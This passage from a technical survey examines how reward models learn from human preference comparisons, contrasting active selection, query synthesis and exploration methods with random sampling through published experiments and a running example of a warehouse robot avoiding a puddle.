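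Biyik and colleagues first shortlist the 200 pairs with the highest mutual information, then pick a varied batch of ten from the shortlist. The *medoid* method groups the pairs into ten clusters by feature difference and takes the most central pair of each, because a cluster's average might be a feature difference that no two trajectories produce. A variant uses only pairs on the outer boundary of the shortlist, which spreads the batch more widely. *Successive elimination* repeatedly finds the two most similar pairs and discards the one with lower mutual information, until ten remain.

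Greedy k-centre selection, which Lee and colleagues test, repeatedly adds the candidate farthest from those already selected, to avoid leaving any candidate far from a selected one. The basic method does not take the model's uncertainty into account. A hybrid version first shortlists the most uncertain candidates and then spreads the batch over them.

A *determinantal point process* combines quality and variety in one formula. It gives each possible batch a probability proportional to the determinant of a matrix built from the scores q of its pairs and the similarities S between them. In its simplest form, the probability of a batch of two is proportional to

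q₁² q₂² (1 − S²)

where S is 1 for identical feature differences and close to 0 for very different ones. Two pairs that both score 0.47 and have a similarity of 0.95 get a value of 0.005. Replacing one of them with a pair that scores only 0.30 but has a similarity of 0.1 raises the value to 0.020, so the varied batch is four times as probable. Finding the most probable batch of ten is also NP-hard, and Biyik and colleagues build it greedily, one pair at a time.

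Active Preference Optimization takes the pairs with the largest widths and updates V only after the whole batch, so it can fill a batch with duplicates. A simple fix is to update V after selecting each pair, without waiting for the answers, since V does not depend on them. Selecting a pair with difference (0, 1) would then immediately reduce the width of its duplicates from 1 to 0.71, so the algorithm could select pairs that differ in other directions.

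A batch can be too varied. When answers are noisy, asking ten similar questions about the puddle helps average out mistakes, so the learner estimates the puddle's penalty more slowly if the batch allows only one of them.

### The cost of scoring

The time to score a pool grows in proportion to its size. With 1,000 weight vectors and 500,000 pairs, each round takes 500 million predictions. This is manageable when a prediction is the product of two short vectors, but not when it requires running a large network. Scoring by confidence width takes only one calculation per pair. Das and colleagues also compute all the feature differences once and store them.

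For neural networks, calculating each item's reward once and then combining the results into pairs takes less compute than evaluating both items again for every pair. A thousand items form 499,500 pairs, so 100 sampled networks need 100,000 evaluations instead of about 100 million.

The drawback is less variety, because the same few items recur in many pairs. If exactly one of 1,000 random warehouse positions is wet, all 999 comparisons between a wet and a dry position use that one. A pool with the same number of comparisons but independently drawn positions would contain nearly 1,000 different wet positions. There is also a 37% chance that none of the 1,000 positions is wet.

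### What selection cannot add

A pool of 100,000 independently drawn pairs contains about 200 mixed comparisons. Ranking the pool by a good score could put all of them first, so that the person answers about 200 questions instead of 100,000. Pools of this size contain an average of 0.1 inside comparisons, and nine out of ten contain none, in which case no score can help find one.

Theoretical guarantees usually ignore the error from sampling the pool. Bıyık and Sadigh prove that two of their batch methods remove at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best possible strategy if they ask b ln(1/ε) times as many questions, where b is the batch size. For batches of ten and ε = 0.05, this is 30 times as many. The proof is pessimistic because it counts only the best question in each batch, but it explicitly leaves out the sampling error, which amounts to assuming that the pool contains the best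 question.

In a simulator, enlarging the pool takes only computing time. The algorithm can draw single positions and consider every way of pairing them, instead of drawing the three million random pairs that an inside comparison requires. About 4,700 random positions give a 95% chance of including two wet ones, which together form an inside comparison.

Sampling two states from a region with a probability of one in a million, such as the stretch of ramp where the robot tips over, takes about 4.7 million draws. The drawn states form 11 trillion pairs, too many to score. An algorithm could instead score each state against one fixed reference state, then form pairs only from the highest-scoring states.

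None of this helps if the items come from a replay buffer or a fixed data set. When one stored position in 100,000 is wet, a pool of 100,000 pairs contains only about two mixed comparisons. A buffer from a robot that never entered the puddle contains none. PEBBLE, a method by Lee and colleagues, partly addresses this by training the policy to visit as many different states as possible before anyone answers a question. This makes the early pool more varied but does not target any particular hazard. The alternative is to construct new items by optimisation or simulation.

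### Regions that the score overlooks

A pool can contain many useful comparisons that the algorithm never selects, because every score depends on the model's own features or predictions. If the features are the same for wet and dry floor, comparing a wet position with a dry one gives the same feature difference as comparing two dry positions. The confidence width is then also the same, so the mixed comparison doesn't score any higher.

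Ensembles can fail even when the inputs do distinguish the region. Different starting weights are meant to make the networks disagree where they have no data, but the networks share an architecture and a training set, so they may all extend the reward of dry floor into the puddle. If they all predict a reward for the puddle within 0.1 units of the reward for dry floor, their predictions for a mixed comparison lie between 0.475 and 0.525, and the variance is at most 0.0006. If the networks split evenly over which of two dry positions is better by one unit, the variance for that comparison is about 0.05. The algorithm would select the dry comparison first, even though all the networks are wrong about the puddle's reward by nearly 6 units.

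Low disagreement can therefore mean either that the answers have settled a question or that the networks make the same mistake. A simple test can distinguish the two for a known hazard. Before collecting any comparisons there, the planner constructs a few pairs that touch the hazard and scores them with the rest of the pool. If they rank below ordinary pairs of dry positions, the algorithm will not select pairs that touch the hazard, however many the pool contains.

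## Measured gains of active selection over random sampling

If one pair in 500 involves the puddle, perfect selection would cut the number of questions about 500-fold. The largest measured saving in the studies below is about eightfold, and on some tasks active selection did worse than random sampling.

Most of these studies used queries about which of two trajectories, segments or texts is better. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) instead used queries about which of several reward functions would make an agent behave best. The table gives the size of each experiment. A run is one repetition of the whole experiment with new random choices.

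| Study | Task | Source of answers | Answers per method | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues (2017) | Simulated robots; Atari games | Simulated | 700; 5,500 | 5; 3 |
| Mindermann and colleagues (2018) | Choosing flights; grid navigation | Simulated | 20 | Not stated |
| Bıyık and colleagues (2020) | Driving and tossing simulators | Simulated | Up to 200 | 5 |
| Bıyık and colleagues (2020) | Mini-golf with a real robot | 10 people | 15 per person | 1 per person |
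| Lee and colleagues (2021) | Simulated four-legged robot | Simulated | 1,000 and 2,000 | 10 |
| Das and colleagues (2024) | Positive film reviews | Sentiment classifier | 250 to 2,000 | Not in main text |
| Zhao and Jun (2026) | Chatbot dialogue | Recorded human answers | Batches of 50 | 50 |
| Zhou and Biyik (2026) | 12 control tasks | Simulated | 60 | 12 |

### Experiments with clear gains

In 2020, Bıyık and colleagues found that a Gaussian process reward model learned considerably faster when pairs were selected by mutual information than when they were selected at random. They used two simulators, one in which another car cuts in front of the learner's car and one in which a robot hits a falling capsule towards some baskets. The candidate trajectories came from random actions, so in most of them the car hardly moves or the robot misses the capsule.

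This result depends on the test set. Bıyık and colleagues picked test trajectories whose features were far apart, because random ones would have been as uninteresting as the random candidates. They warn that if the test set is too large, most of its trajectories are uninteresting, and random selection can then look as good as active selection or even better.

In the mini-golf study, ten people each gave the eight targets different scores, then answered 15 actively selected questions, 15 random questions, and five more random questions used as a test. The reward model trained on selected questions predicted 74% of the test answers, compared with 62% for the model trained on random questions. The participants also watched the best shot according to each model and rated it out of nine. The average rating was 6.9 for the model trained on selected questions and 5.1 for the other. Both differences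 were statistically significant, but the test had only 50 answers in total, so the difference in accuracy amounts to about six answers.

A third method in the same study selected its questions actively but used a linear reward model. It also predicted 62% of the answers, and its shots averaged a rating of only 3.4. A linear reward over speed and angle is always highest near the extremes, so it cannot represent a preference for a target in the middle. In this study, choosing a suitable reward model mattered at least as much as choosing the questions.

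Mindermann and colleagues found that active selection of questions did substantially better than random selection, and that the advantage became more important as learning went on. They measured how much reward an agent lost in 100 new environments after learning in a single training environment. The agent either picked one of 100 flights, each described by 20 features, or moved around a grid, approaching "hot" objects and avoiding "cold" ones. Each question offered five reward functions, drawn from 100 candidates. Adding options to each question one at a time takes little compute, and it worked as well as searching through 10,000 random questions.

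A random question late in learning may be unlikely to address the little uncertainty that remains. Suppose the warehouse robot has to learn the weights of ten common features and the penalty for the puddle. At first, almost any comparison helps to estimate the common weights, so active selection saves few comparisons. Once those weights are known, only one random comparison in 500 adds anything useful, so the possible saving approaches 500-fold.

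The conditions in that experiment were close to ideal for active selection. Unlike a neural reward model, the algorithm had exact probabilities for a million possible reward functions, including the true one, and the correct noise level for the simulated person.

The eightfold reduction in answers comes from Active Preference Optimization, which selects pairs by confidence width. In 2024, Das and colleagues used it to train a reward model to score positive film reviews higher. They had 5,000 pairs of texts written by GPT-2, a small language model, and used a sentiment classifier to supply the answers. A reward model trained on 250 selected answers (5% of the pairs) was more accurate on 2,000 validation pairs than one trained on 2,000 random answers (40%). They then used reward models to tune GPT-2. The version tuned with a reward model trained on 500 selected answers beat the version that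 used 2,000 random answers in 60% of cases.

Das and colleagues found the same 60% win rate on chatbot dialogues, with 2,000 answers for both methods. However, they built the training set to contain many close pairs. Pairs whose rewards differed by less than 1 made up 56% of it, compared with about 43% of the collection it came from. They say random selection is more likely to hurt performance in such a set. The result therefore applies to a difficult pool, and the gain may be smaller on an ordinary one. With 2,000 test prompts, the sampling error of the win rate is only about one percentage point, but this excludes variation between training runs.

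### Experiments with small or negative gains

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tested a method that chose the pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed most. When they replaced this step with random selection and left the rest of the system unchanged, performance improved on some tasks. They had wanted to choose pairs by the expected value of the information in an answer, and they describe disagreement as a crude approximation to it.

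In Lee and colleagues' 2021 benchmark, selecting pairs by disagreement or by the entropy of one network's prediction produced better policies for a simulated four-legged robot than uniform sampling did. Selecting pairs for coverage, so that they were as different from each other as possible, gave no improvement over uniform sampling and took longer. Selecting by uncertainty alone also worked better than combining uncertainty with coverage.

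The distance measure may explain why selecting for coverage failed. It joins the states in each 50-step segment into one long list of numbers and calculates the distance between two segments' lists. By this measure, two clips of the same walk that start half a stride apart are very different, although a person would judge them equally good. Selecting for coverage could therefore use up questions on differences that have nothing to do with reward.

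Coverage did better in Zhao and Jun's 2026 experiments, which measured it in the features of a language model. They trained a linear reward model on recorded human preferences between chatbot answers and compared their own selection rule with five others, including random selection. D-optimal design, which covers the feature directions without regard to the preferences, did well early on but improved little after that. Choosing the pairs with the smallest predicted difference in reward did worse at first, probably because an untrained model can't predict which pairs are close, but eventually came near the best method.

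The paper's own rule, which combines the confidence width with the predicted difference, was the most accurate throughout. The result suggests selecting for coverage at first and for uncertainty later. Comparing a method with random sampling at a single budget can also be misleading, because the method may look good after 200 answers and poor after 2,000, or the reverse.

Zhou and Biyik's 2026 experiments are the most useful for finding out when active selection fails, because they varied the score used to select questions separately from the reward model. They compared five ways of tracking a neural network's uncertainty on 12 tasks, including simulated walking, maze navigation and twirling a pen with a robot hand. All five did at least as well with questions selected by mutual information as with random questions. Disagreement and entropy each did worse than random selection for at least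 one of the five.

As in the mini-golf study, the choice of reward model mattered about as much as the choice of questions. Even with random questions, Zhou and Biyik's method fitted the held-out answers at least as well as the four alternatives. The differences in fit had little effect on behaviour. Policies trained on the reward models from all five active methods performed about equally well, and as well as or slightly worse than policies trained on the true reward.

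### Testing the possible causes

The advantage of active selection should depend heavily on how rare useful pairs are. In the simplest case, where a fraction f of the pairs are equally useful and the rest are worthless, random sampling needs 1/f times as many questions as perfect selection. An eightfold saving would fit a pool in which one pair in eight is useful, and a 500-fold saving would require a pool like the warehouse's. The tossing simulator fits this account because most random trajectories never touch the capsule. The growing advantage in the flight task fits it too. But rarity cannot explain why mutual information succeeded where disagreement and entropy failed, since Zhou and Biyik used the same tasks for all three.

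The experiments provide little evidence about regions missing from the pool, because random and active selection normally drew on the same candidates. Mindermann and colleagues point out that their method cannot learn the weight of a feature that never appears in the training environment. In their main example, a customer designs a reward function for a program that buys plane tickets. She forgets to penalise overnight flights because the program never picks one during training. A well-chosen question can reveal that she dislikes them, but only because the training environment contains an overnight flight to ask about.

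Lee and colleagues used a simulated teacher who could declare a tie, and found that selecting pairs by uncertainty led to better policies even though it produced more ties than other methods did. A tie is informative if the model had expected a clear winner. This result is evidence against the common suspicion that noisy answers reduce the gains from active selection, since uncertainty scores tend to select pairs that are hard to judge.

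Close comparisons would cause trouble if people made more mistakes on them than the model assumes, or judged them by something the reward model leaves out. An algorithm could then keep selecting pairs that no answer will settle. Selection by entropy is especially vulnerable to this, while selection by mutual information allows for the expected noise, which may be one reason for its better record. Carelessness alone does not explain a failure on close comparisons. If a tenth of all answers are random, a comparison between equally good items loses only 19% of its information, far less than one with an obvious answer.

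Poor uncertainty estimates are the explanation with the most direct support. Zhou and Biyik found that changing the score or the method of tracking uncertainty could determine whether active selection beat random selection. Ensembles give especially rough estimates because they contain few networks. If the predictions of different networks follow a normal distribution, a variance estimated from three networks has a standard error as large as the variance itself. The standard error falls to 71% of the variance with five networks and 14% with 100. An algorithm that picks the highest scores from a large pool will therefore pick many pairs whose scores are high by chance.

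But ensemble size cannot be the whole explanation. Lee and colleagues beat uniform sampling with an ensemble of three, and even selecting queries by a single network's entropy worked on their robot. Zhou and Biyik normally drew 100 networks for their own method and compared it with an ensemble of five, but their method still did best when they limited every method to five networks. Where the sampled networks differ seems to matter more than how many there are.

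Active selection can also bias the reward model if the model cannot represent the true reward, because the fitted weights then depend on which pairs the algorithm chose. For example, if the puddle's penalty rises faster as the water gets deeper, a linear model would learn a small weight on depth from questions about damp floor and a large one from questions about deep water. When the model can represent the true reward, an unusual mix of pairs does little harm, because every answer is evidence about the same weights.

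This may have hurt the linear method in the mini-golf study, since it mostly explored shots at the edge of the robot's range. Bıyık and colleagues did not train a linear model on random questions, so we can't separate the effect of question selection from the model's limits. For the same reason, accuracy on selected pairs does not indicate accuracy on ordinary ones. Anyone who collects comparisons actively still needs a separate random sample to test average performance.

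The time an active method takes to compute each question can offset the benefit of asking fewer questions. Zhou and Biyik report that the slowest of their five methods took over 40 times as long as the fastest. In the flight and grid tasks, Mindermann and colleagues needed a few seconds per question for the type that required the most computation, which is as long as Christiano and colleagues' raters took to answer a question. If a person answers in four seconds and then waits four seconds for the next question, active selection has to halve the number of questions to take no more of her time than random sampling. Selecting questions in batches avoids most of the waiting.

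### What the tests measured

Real people answered the questions in only two of the main comparisons, the mini-golf study and Zhao and Jun's chatbot experiment. The chatbot experiment used existing answers, with one fixed answer per pair, so repeating a question could not average out a mistake, and the experiment could not show whether people tire of a long series of difficult choices.

Zhou and Biyik also tested their five methods on answers from a crowd of human raters. None predicted these answers well, which they attribute to disagreements between the raters. Simulated answers don't have this problem because they all come from a single reward function, often with the same noise model that the learner uses. Tests with simulated answers are therefore likely to overstate how well an algorithm estimates its own uncertainty.

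None of the headline results measures performance in a specific rare region. Zhao and Jun tested on held-out pairs from the same data set, and the mini-golf study tested on random shots. Rare regions hardly affect accuracy on such tests, so the 12-point gain in mini-golf must come mostly from common cases.

The simulated driving and tossing tests come closer to measuring performance on rare cases, because their spread-out test trajectories gave unusual behaviour more weight. Using 100 new environments in the flight and grid tasks also penalises an agent that has learned nothing about a feature that was unimportant during training. Neither set of results separates out rare cases. The published gains therefore show that active selection can learn common preferences faster. The arithmetic and the theorem of Das and colleagues make an advantage on rare hazards plausible, but these experiments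 did not measure it directly.

### When random sampling is enough

Random sampling works well if every region that matters is common in the data. If the puddle covered a tenth of the floor, a thousand random comparisons would include about 180 mixed comparisons and ten inside ones. Perfect selection could then reduce the number of questions needed for a given number of mixed comparisons by a factor of at most 5.6. For a linear reward model, the equivalent condition is that no important feature direction has a small eigenvalue.

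Random sampling is also enough if only average performance matters and the reward model will be used on the same mix of cases it was trained on. One example is a recommendation system that loses only a little when it misjudges a rare item. For the warehouse robot, average performance is not all that matters, because one trip through the puddle can destroy its motors.

With a fixed pool, the advantage of selection shrinks as the budget approaches the size of the pool. A random half of the pool contains about half of the useful pairs, so perfect selection can at most double the number of useful answers. If the budget covers every pair, both methods produce the same data set, and selection can only change the order in which the answers arrive.

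Random sampling may also be the better choice when the uncertainty estimates are untested. To check, the planner can run a pilot, collecting a few hundred answers with each method and comparing the two reward models on the same test pairs, which should include pairs built for each known hazard. If the actively trained model does no better on those pairs, the planner can keep random sampling for ordinary cases.

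However, the random data may be inadequate even if the two methods tie in a pilot. If neither data set contains a wet position, the two reward models can agree on every test pair from dry floor even though no data support their predictions about the puddle.

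## Generating comparisons in states the pool does not contain

A planner who knows about the puddle can place one simulated robot in the water and another on dry floor, then ask the person which position is better. This takes one question, while random sampling takes 1,500 for a 95% chance of a mixed comparison. Constructing the items to be compared is called *query synthesis*.

Placing states by hand is slow and works only for regions that someone can describe. The alternatives are to search for useful states with an algorithm or to have the agent explore so that its own behaviour produces them.

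### Searching for rare states

Bobu and colleagues compared several ways of finding rare states while teaching a robot nine spatial concepts, such as "above", "near" and "upright". Each label was a yes-or-no answer to whether a concept applied to one arrangement of objects. For seven of the nine concepts, random arrangements produced an average of 0.08 positive labels for every negative one, or about seven positives in every 100 labels. Positives were common only for "near" and "forward".

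The robot could construct its next question in three ways:

- *Random* draws a new arrangement from the simulator.
- *Confusion* looks for an arrangement on the boundary of the concept, where the current network's output is closest to 0.5. It draws many candidates, keeps the best, draws new ones around those, and repeats.
- *Augment* takes an arrangement that the person has already labelled, from whichever class is rarer, and adds noise to it.

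Active questions helped more when positives were rarer. Random questions already did well for "near" and "forward", but active questions helped considerably for the other seven concepts, and augmentation helped most when labels were few. No strategy won on every concept, but the most consistent one chose between the random and confusion strategies by chance each time. With augmentation, accuracy could reach 80% after 500 labels.

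The test set contained equal numbers of positives and negatives, so the rare class made up half the score. A network that always answered "no" would score 50% on it but about 93% on random arrangements. The experiment is therefore better evidence about rare states than the tests of active selection on ordinary held-out pairs.

Augmentation would also work well in the warehouse. Suppose the person has labelled a position at the centre of the puddle. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 10 cm in each direction produces a new position in the water 80% of the time. Two such positions form an inside comparison 64% of the time, compared with one in a million for a random pair.

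However, augmentation needs a first positive example. When seven labels in 100 are positive, the first batch of 100 random labels almost always contains one. For the puddle, the chance is under 10%, and reaching a 95% chance takes about 3,000 labels. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the method finds regions as rare as the puddle.

### Labels and demonstrations

A person can provide the first positive example. In a demonstration query, she moves the objects in the simulator until they show the concept, or until they clearly don't. For most concepts, the network learned much more from demonstrations than from the same number of random labels.

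An expert user needed 10 minutes to give 100 demonstrations but only 2 minutes to give 100 labels. If half the demonstrations are positive, she produces five positives a minute. Labeling random states at the average ratio produces 3.7 a minute, along with many more negatives, so demonstrations have only a small advantage. For a region as rare as the puddle, random labels would produce one positive every 20 minutes, while demonstrations would produce 100 in the same time. The two methods produce positives at the same rate when about a tenth of random states are positive.

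Actively chosen labels can take less time to collect than demonstrations. Bobu and colleagues' complete system classified at least 80% of test cases correctly after 200 demonstrations, which take 20 minutes. It reached the same level for most concepts after 500 active labels, which take 10 minutes. Bobu and colleagues suggest starting with demonstrations and then switching to labels. The demonstrations would also provide the first positive example for augmentation.

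These times come from one expert, and the answers were generated by a formula for each concept. Flipping up to 10% of the labels at random did limited damage, but flipping 25% made the learned concepts much worse. Real people's mistakes may also be less evenly spread, for instance if they always misjudge the same kind of arrangement.

### Turning a few hundred answers into 80,000

The robot's camera produces a point cloud, a set of points on the visible surfaces, rather than the exact position of each object. Learning a concept from point clouds takes far more labels than a person can give. Perceptual Concept Bootstrapping is named for how it works around this problem.

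First, a small network learns the concept from the person's labels, using the objects' exact positions, orientations and sizes, which the simulator provides. This network then labels 80,000 random simulated scenes, and a second network learns the concept from the point clouds of those scenes. At the average ratio, about 5,900 of the scenes would be positive. Random sampling is adequate at this stage because no person has to label the scenes.

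For the six concepts that depend on an object's shape and orientation, a network trained directly on point clouds with only the human labels did no better than chance. The two-step method succeeded on most of them. But any mistake the small network makes in a region carries over to all the labels there.

Bobu and colleagues also asked the person up to three questions about the inputs, such as whether the sizes of the objects matter. The answers let them delete irrelevant inputs, which sped up learning for all nine concepts. For the warehouse, asking once whether the robot's heading affects the danger of the puddle could remove a dimension.

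A yes-or-no label doesn't show how bad the puddle is compared with other hazards. But a network that recognises wet positions can help construct comparisons, because it can find positions on either side of the boundary without the person having to label each one.

### Constructing pairs of trajectories

Trajectories are harder to construct than single states, because each step has to follow from the one before. *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues, 2026) constructs only the starting state and uses two controllers to produce the rest of each trajectory. MPC, or model predictive control, plans a short trajectory that minimises an objective function, carries out the first action, and plans again. The learner uses the comparisons to infer which objective the person wants.

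In each round, the algorithm picks the starting state that is farthest from all earlier ones. From that state, it runs the latest learned controller and then one picked at random from a collection that includes earlier learned controllers. The person compares the two trajectories, the algorithm refits the objective, and the new controller joins the collection. Both trajectories start from the same state because an easier start would make a trajectory look better regardless of how well its controller performed.

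El Hasnaouy and colleagues ran their tests on a simulated row of three objects joined by springs, with forces acting on the outer two. A simulated person preferred the trajectory that came to rest sooner and broke ties by choosing the one with the smaller peak force. Every method began with the same 20 comparisons. One then added 20 synthesised comparisons, while another added 20 selected from a pool of 280. The researchers compared both with a controller trained on all 300 comparisons, testing each from 200 new starting states.

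| Training comparisons | Starts on which it beat the 300-comparison controller | Average settling time (steps) | Longest settling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | – | 8.86 | 17 |
| 40, including 20 selected from the pool | 101 of 200 | 8.48 | 13 |
| 40, including 20 synthesised | 98 of 200 | 9.55 | 19 |

Forty well-chosen comparisons were about as useful as 300. But synthesis did no better than selection, which is unsurprising because the pool's starting states came from the whole permitted range and left no obvious gap for synthesis to fill. Of the 98 wins for synthesis, 61 came from the tie-break on force.

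The count of 40 also leaves out some human effort. In each round, the algorithm fitted the objective twice and kept the version that settled faster on ten test starts. El Hasnaouy and colleagues note that this step would require asking a real person more questions. They also warn that the synthesis method can get stuck, because nothing in it encourages the controllers to try new behaviour.

### Optimising both items at once

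Info-Synth computes both items in a comparison. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each person has an ideal point w in the space of items and tends to prefer the item closer to it. For the warehouse robot, w might consist of an ideal speed and an ideal distance from the shelves.

Under the usual version of this model, answers become more reliable as the two items move apart. Nadagouda and colleagues argue that people also struggle when two items are entirely dissimilar, because they have no common ground for comparing them. Their model therefore makes the noise grow with each item's squared distance from the ideal:

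P(p preferred to q) = logistic( (‖w − q‖² − ‖w − p‖²) / (σ₀ √(‖w − q‖⁴ + ‖w − p‖⁴)) )

Here σ₀ sets the overall noise level. Suppose the current estimate of the ideal speed is 1.0 metres per second and the true ideal is 1.1, so the faster speed in each row of the table is better. The table uses σ₀ = 0.3 and scales the usual model to match in the middle row.

| Speeds compared (m/s) | Chance of picking the better one, usual model | Chance of picking the better one, Info-Synth's model |
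|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 1.01 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 0 and 2 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Info-Synth looks for the pair with the highest mutual information in three steps:

1. It centres the pair on the current estimate of w, which makes both answers equally likely.
2. It places the two items along the direction in which w is most uncertain.
3. It searches for the best distance between them, which is a search over a single number.

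If the ideal speed is uncertain by 0.3 and the ideal distance from the shelves by 0.1, the two items differ only in speed, so the person might compare 0.7 with 1.3 metres per second. As with confidence width, changing the units of a feature can change which direction the algorithm picks.

This takes much less computation than scoring every pair in a large pool. In tests on synthetic data, Info-Synth located the ideal point more accurately than random synthesis. It also beat an earlier synthesis method when answers were noisy, but the two performed very similarly when noise was low. Nadagouda and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier method is an imperfect baseline, since it wasn't designed for their response model. They also used Info-Synth to tune the controller of a simulated wheeled robot. It gave the lowest tracking error in every experiment, although selection from a pool came close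 in some.

When only a fixed set of items is available, the method finds the pairs most similar to the ideal pair and calculates mutual information only for those. On a data set of text summaries, this predicted preferences about as well as scoring every pair and took much less time.

Info-Synth is less suited to finding hazards. A reward based on distance from an ideal point falls in every direction from a single peak, so it can't represent a puddle in the middle of good floor. All of the comparisons it generates are also centred on what the person seems to like best, so it would refine the robot's cruising speed efficiently but never generate a comparison involving a wet position far from the estimated ideal.

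### Sending the agent to new places

If the agent itself visits more of the state space, ordinary sampling from its replay buffer will cover more too. In PEBBLE's training before the first question, the agent tries to maximise the entropy of the states it visits. For a floor divided into cells, with a share pᵢ of the agent's time in cell i, this entropy is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Suppose the floor has 1,000 puddle-sized cells. If a robot divides its time equally between the 50 cells of its usual route, the entropy of its visits is ln 50, or 3.9. If it covers the whole floor evenly, the entropy reaches its maximum of ln 1,000, or 6.9. In a continuous space, one can estimate the entropy from the distance between each visited state and its nearest neighbours. A state far from its neighbours is in a rarely visited area, so going there raises the estimate.

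Covering the space evenly would increase the puddle's share of the buffer from one position in 100,000 to one in 1,000, and reduce the number of comparisons needed for a 95% chance of a mixed one from 150,000 to 1,500. Even coverage can't raise the share further, because it gives each region a share equal to its volume. The stretch of ramp where the robot tips over would still make up only a millionth of the six-dimensional state space.

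A second approach keeps the agent exploring while people make comparisons. RUNE, a method from 2022, adds a bonus to the learned reward wherever an ensemble of reward models disagrees. The bonus leads the agent to states where the reward is uncertain, so later comparisons can include them.

Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, extend the bonus to two other kinds of uncertainty. Their agent trains one ensemble to predict rewards, another to predict the next state, and a third to predict the long-run value of a state. It imagines many short trajectories and scores each one by

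sum over the steps of (reward + λ₁ · reward uncertainty + λ₂ · next-state uncertainty) + final value + λ₃ · value uncertainty

with later terms discounted. The agent carries out the first action of the best trajectory and then plans again. Once people have answered the last question, it stops seeking uncertainty and follows an ordinary learned policy.

Suppose the predicted reward is 5.0 for the dry route, with an uncertainty of 0.1, and 4.5 for the wet route, with an uncertainty of 2.0. When collecting data, it is useful to be optimistic and add the uncertainty to the predicted reward. If the uncertainty has a weight of 1, the scores are 5.1 and 6.5, so the robot tries the wet route. The pessimistic policy of Zhu and colleagues, which is useful for acting on the data afterwards, subtracts the uncertainty instead. The scores are then 4.9 and 2.5, so the robot takes the dry route.

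Nabail and colleagues tested UBP2 on ten simulated robot-arm tasks, with simulated answers. Its success rate, averaged over training, was 76.1%, compared with 60.8% for RUNE. They then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered.

| Version of UBP2 | Average success |
|---|---|
| Complete | 76.1% |
| Without reward uncertainty | 75.5% |
| Without value uncertainty | 74.3% |
| Without next-state uncertainty | 69.8% |
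| Without optimistic choice of questions | 69.3% |
| Without any of these | 62.6% |

Removing the bonus for reward uncertainty made almost no difference on average, although this bonus is the one most directly related to missing comparisons. Exploring where the next state was hard to predict helped more. One possible reason is that the members of a reward ensemble tend to make similar predictions where they have no data. The differences between versions are uncertain, since each version had only about five runs per task and results on single tasks varied a lot.

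Choosing questions optimistically favours segments with both high predicted reward and high uncertainty, which concentrates human answers on behaviour that might be good. This method would miss the puddle if the reward model already scored wet floor low for the wrong reasons, but that error is less likely to affect what the robot does.

### Drawing each batch from the latest policy

A simpler option is to collect comparisons in several rounds, each time from the latest policy. Christiano and colleagues got better results this way than by collecting them all at the start.

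Kim and colleagues explain the benefit for language models. They analyse direct preference optimisation (DPO), which tunes a policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. If the first batch is large enough, the updated policy is closer to the best one, so its responses cover the relevant feature directions better and make the next batch more informative.

Their bounds use the coverage number C, here for the best policy relative to the starting one. Let R be the largest size the policy's weights may have, and ε the error allowed in them. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, the number of comparisons needed is at least

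C/ε²

in the worst case if they all come from the starting policy, and about the larger of

R²/ε² and C · ln(R/ε)

if each batch comes from the latest policy. With C = 250, R = 3 and ε = 0.1, these are 25,000 and 900. Poor coverage multiplies the entire cost of a fixed data set, but with repeated rounds it mostly affects the cost of getting started.

The first batch must still contain on the order of C comparisons, because until then the learner has nothing else to sample from. Kim and colleagues also propose drawing half of each batch from a fixed design that covers every feature direction. This removes C from the bound and needs only two rounds, but it works only if someone can produce the responses the design requires.

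In a chat experiment, a separate reward model answered the comparisons. After three rounds of new comparisons, the tuned language model had a length-adjusted win rate of 45.4% against a reference model, compared with 41.3% after three passes over a fixed set and 32.0% for the untuned model. Some of the gain over the fixed set may come from having more answered comparisons, since each round added new ones.

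The theory concerns how well the data cover the best policy, not the whole state space. If the best route avoids the puddle, each round will contain fewer wet positions than the last. This loss of coverage could harm a new agent trained on the same rewards, as in McKinney and colleagues' experiments. Batches from the latest policy therefore don't replace constructed comparisons for known hazards.

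### Impossible or unreadable questions

An optimiser that can change every coordinate may construct a state that could never occur, such as a robot half inside a shelf. When Bobu and colleagues' robot optimised where to place an object, the object sometimes collided with the one beside it because the search did not rule out collisions. A person's answer about such a state may give little information about the reward of states that can occur.

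El Hasnaouy and colleagues construct only the starting state and simulate the rest, which keeps the motion physically possible as far as the simulator is accurate. The starting state can still be unreachable. One check is to search for a route to it from an ordinary state and discard the question if there is none.

Questions can also be possible but hard to read. Two clips may differ only in a joint speed that nobody can see, or a puddle may be invisible from the camera's angle. Info-Synth's response model allows for pairs that are too similar or too different, but it measures this by distance between features, not by what a person can see. A small trial with a "can't tell" option would show which constructed questions people can't read. If they often choose that option for wet positions, the planner needs to improve the picture, because more questions of the same kind won't help.

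### Working without a simulator

Most of these methods need a simulator or at least a model of how the system moves. UBP2 learns its own model from experience, so it can start without one. But a model trained only on dry floor may predict that the wheels will grip just as well in water, which would make a simulated trip through the puddle look harmless.

When the comparisons are between single states, people can sometimes stage the scene. A technician could push a switched-off robot into the puddle and photograph it. A hundred such photographs would supply many mixed and inside comparisons. Staging works less well for hazards that depend on motion, such as a fast turn on a ramp with a heavy load.

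If there is only a fixed set of recordings, the planner can at least ask about the parts that affect behaviour. OPRIDE does this, and although its full name includes the words "in-dataset exploration", it never sends the agent anywhere new. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, train several reward models, work out from each one how much future reward to expect along the recorded trajectories, and pick the pair of trajectories A and B with the largest

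| (V₁(A) − V₂(A)) − (V₁(B) − V₂(B)) |

where V₁ and V₂ are the values under two of the models. Suppose both models value the detour at 7.5, but one values the direct route at 8 and the other at 2. The score for comparing the two routes is 6. If the models disagree equally about a puddle in a far corner that the robot can easily avoid, the values hardly differ and the score is close to zero.

With ten comparisons per task, OPRIDE averaged 65.3 on ten simulated robot-arm tasks, while four other methods scored between 25.0 and 57.0. The benefit depended heavily on the task. For inserting a peg, OPRIDE scored 79.0, compared with 13.8 when Yang and colleagues picked the questions at random and 9.7 when they picked those on which the reward models disagreed. For reaching a target, OPRIDE scored 88.0, compared with 83.3 for random questions and 86.6 for those on which the models disagreed.

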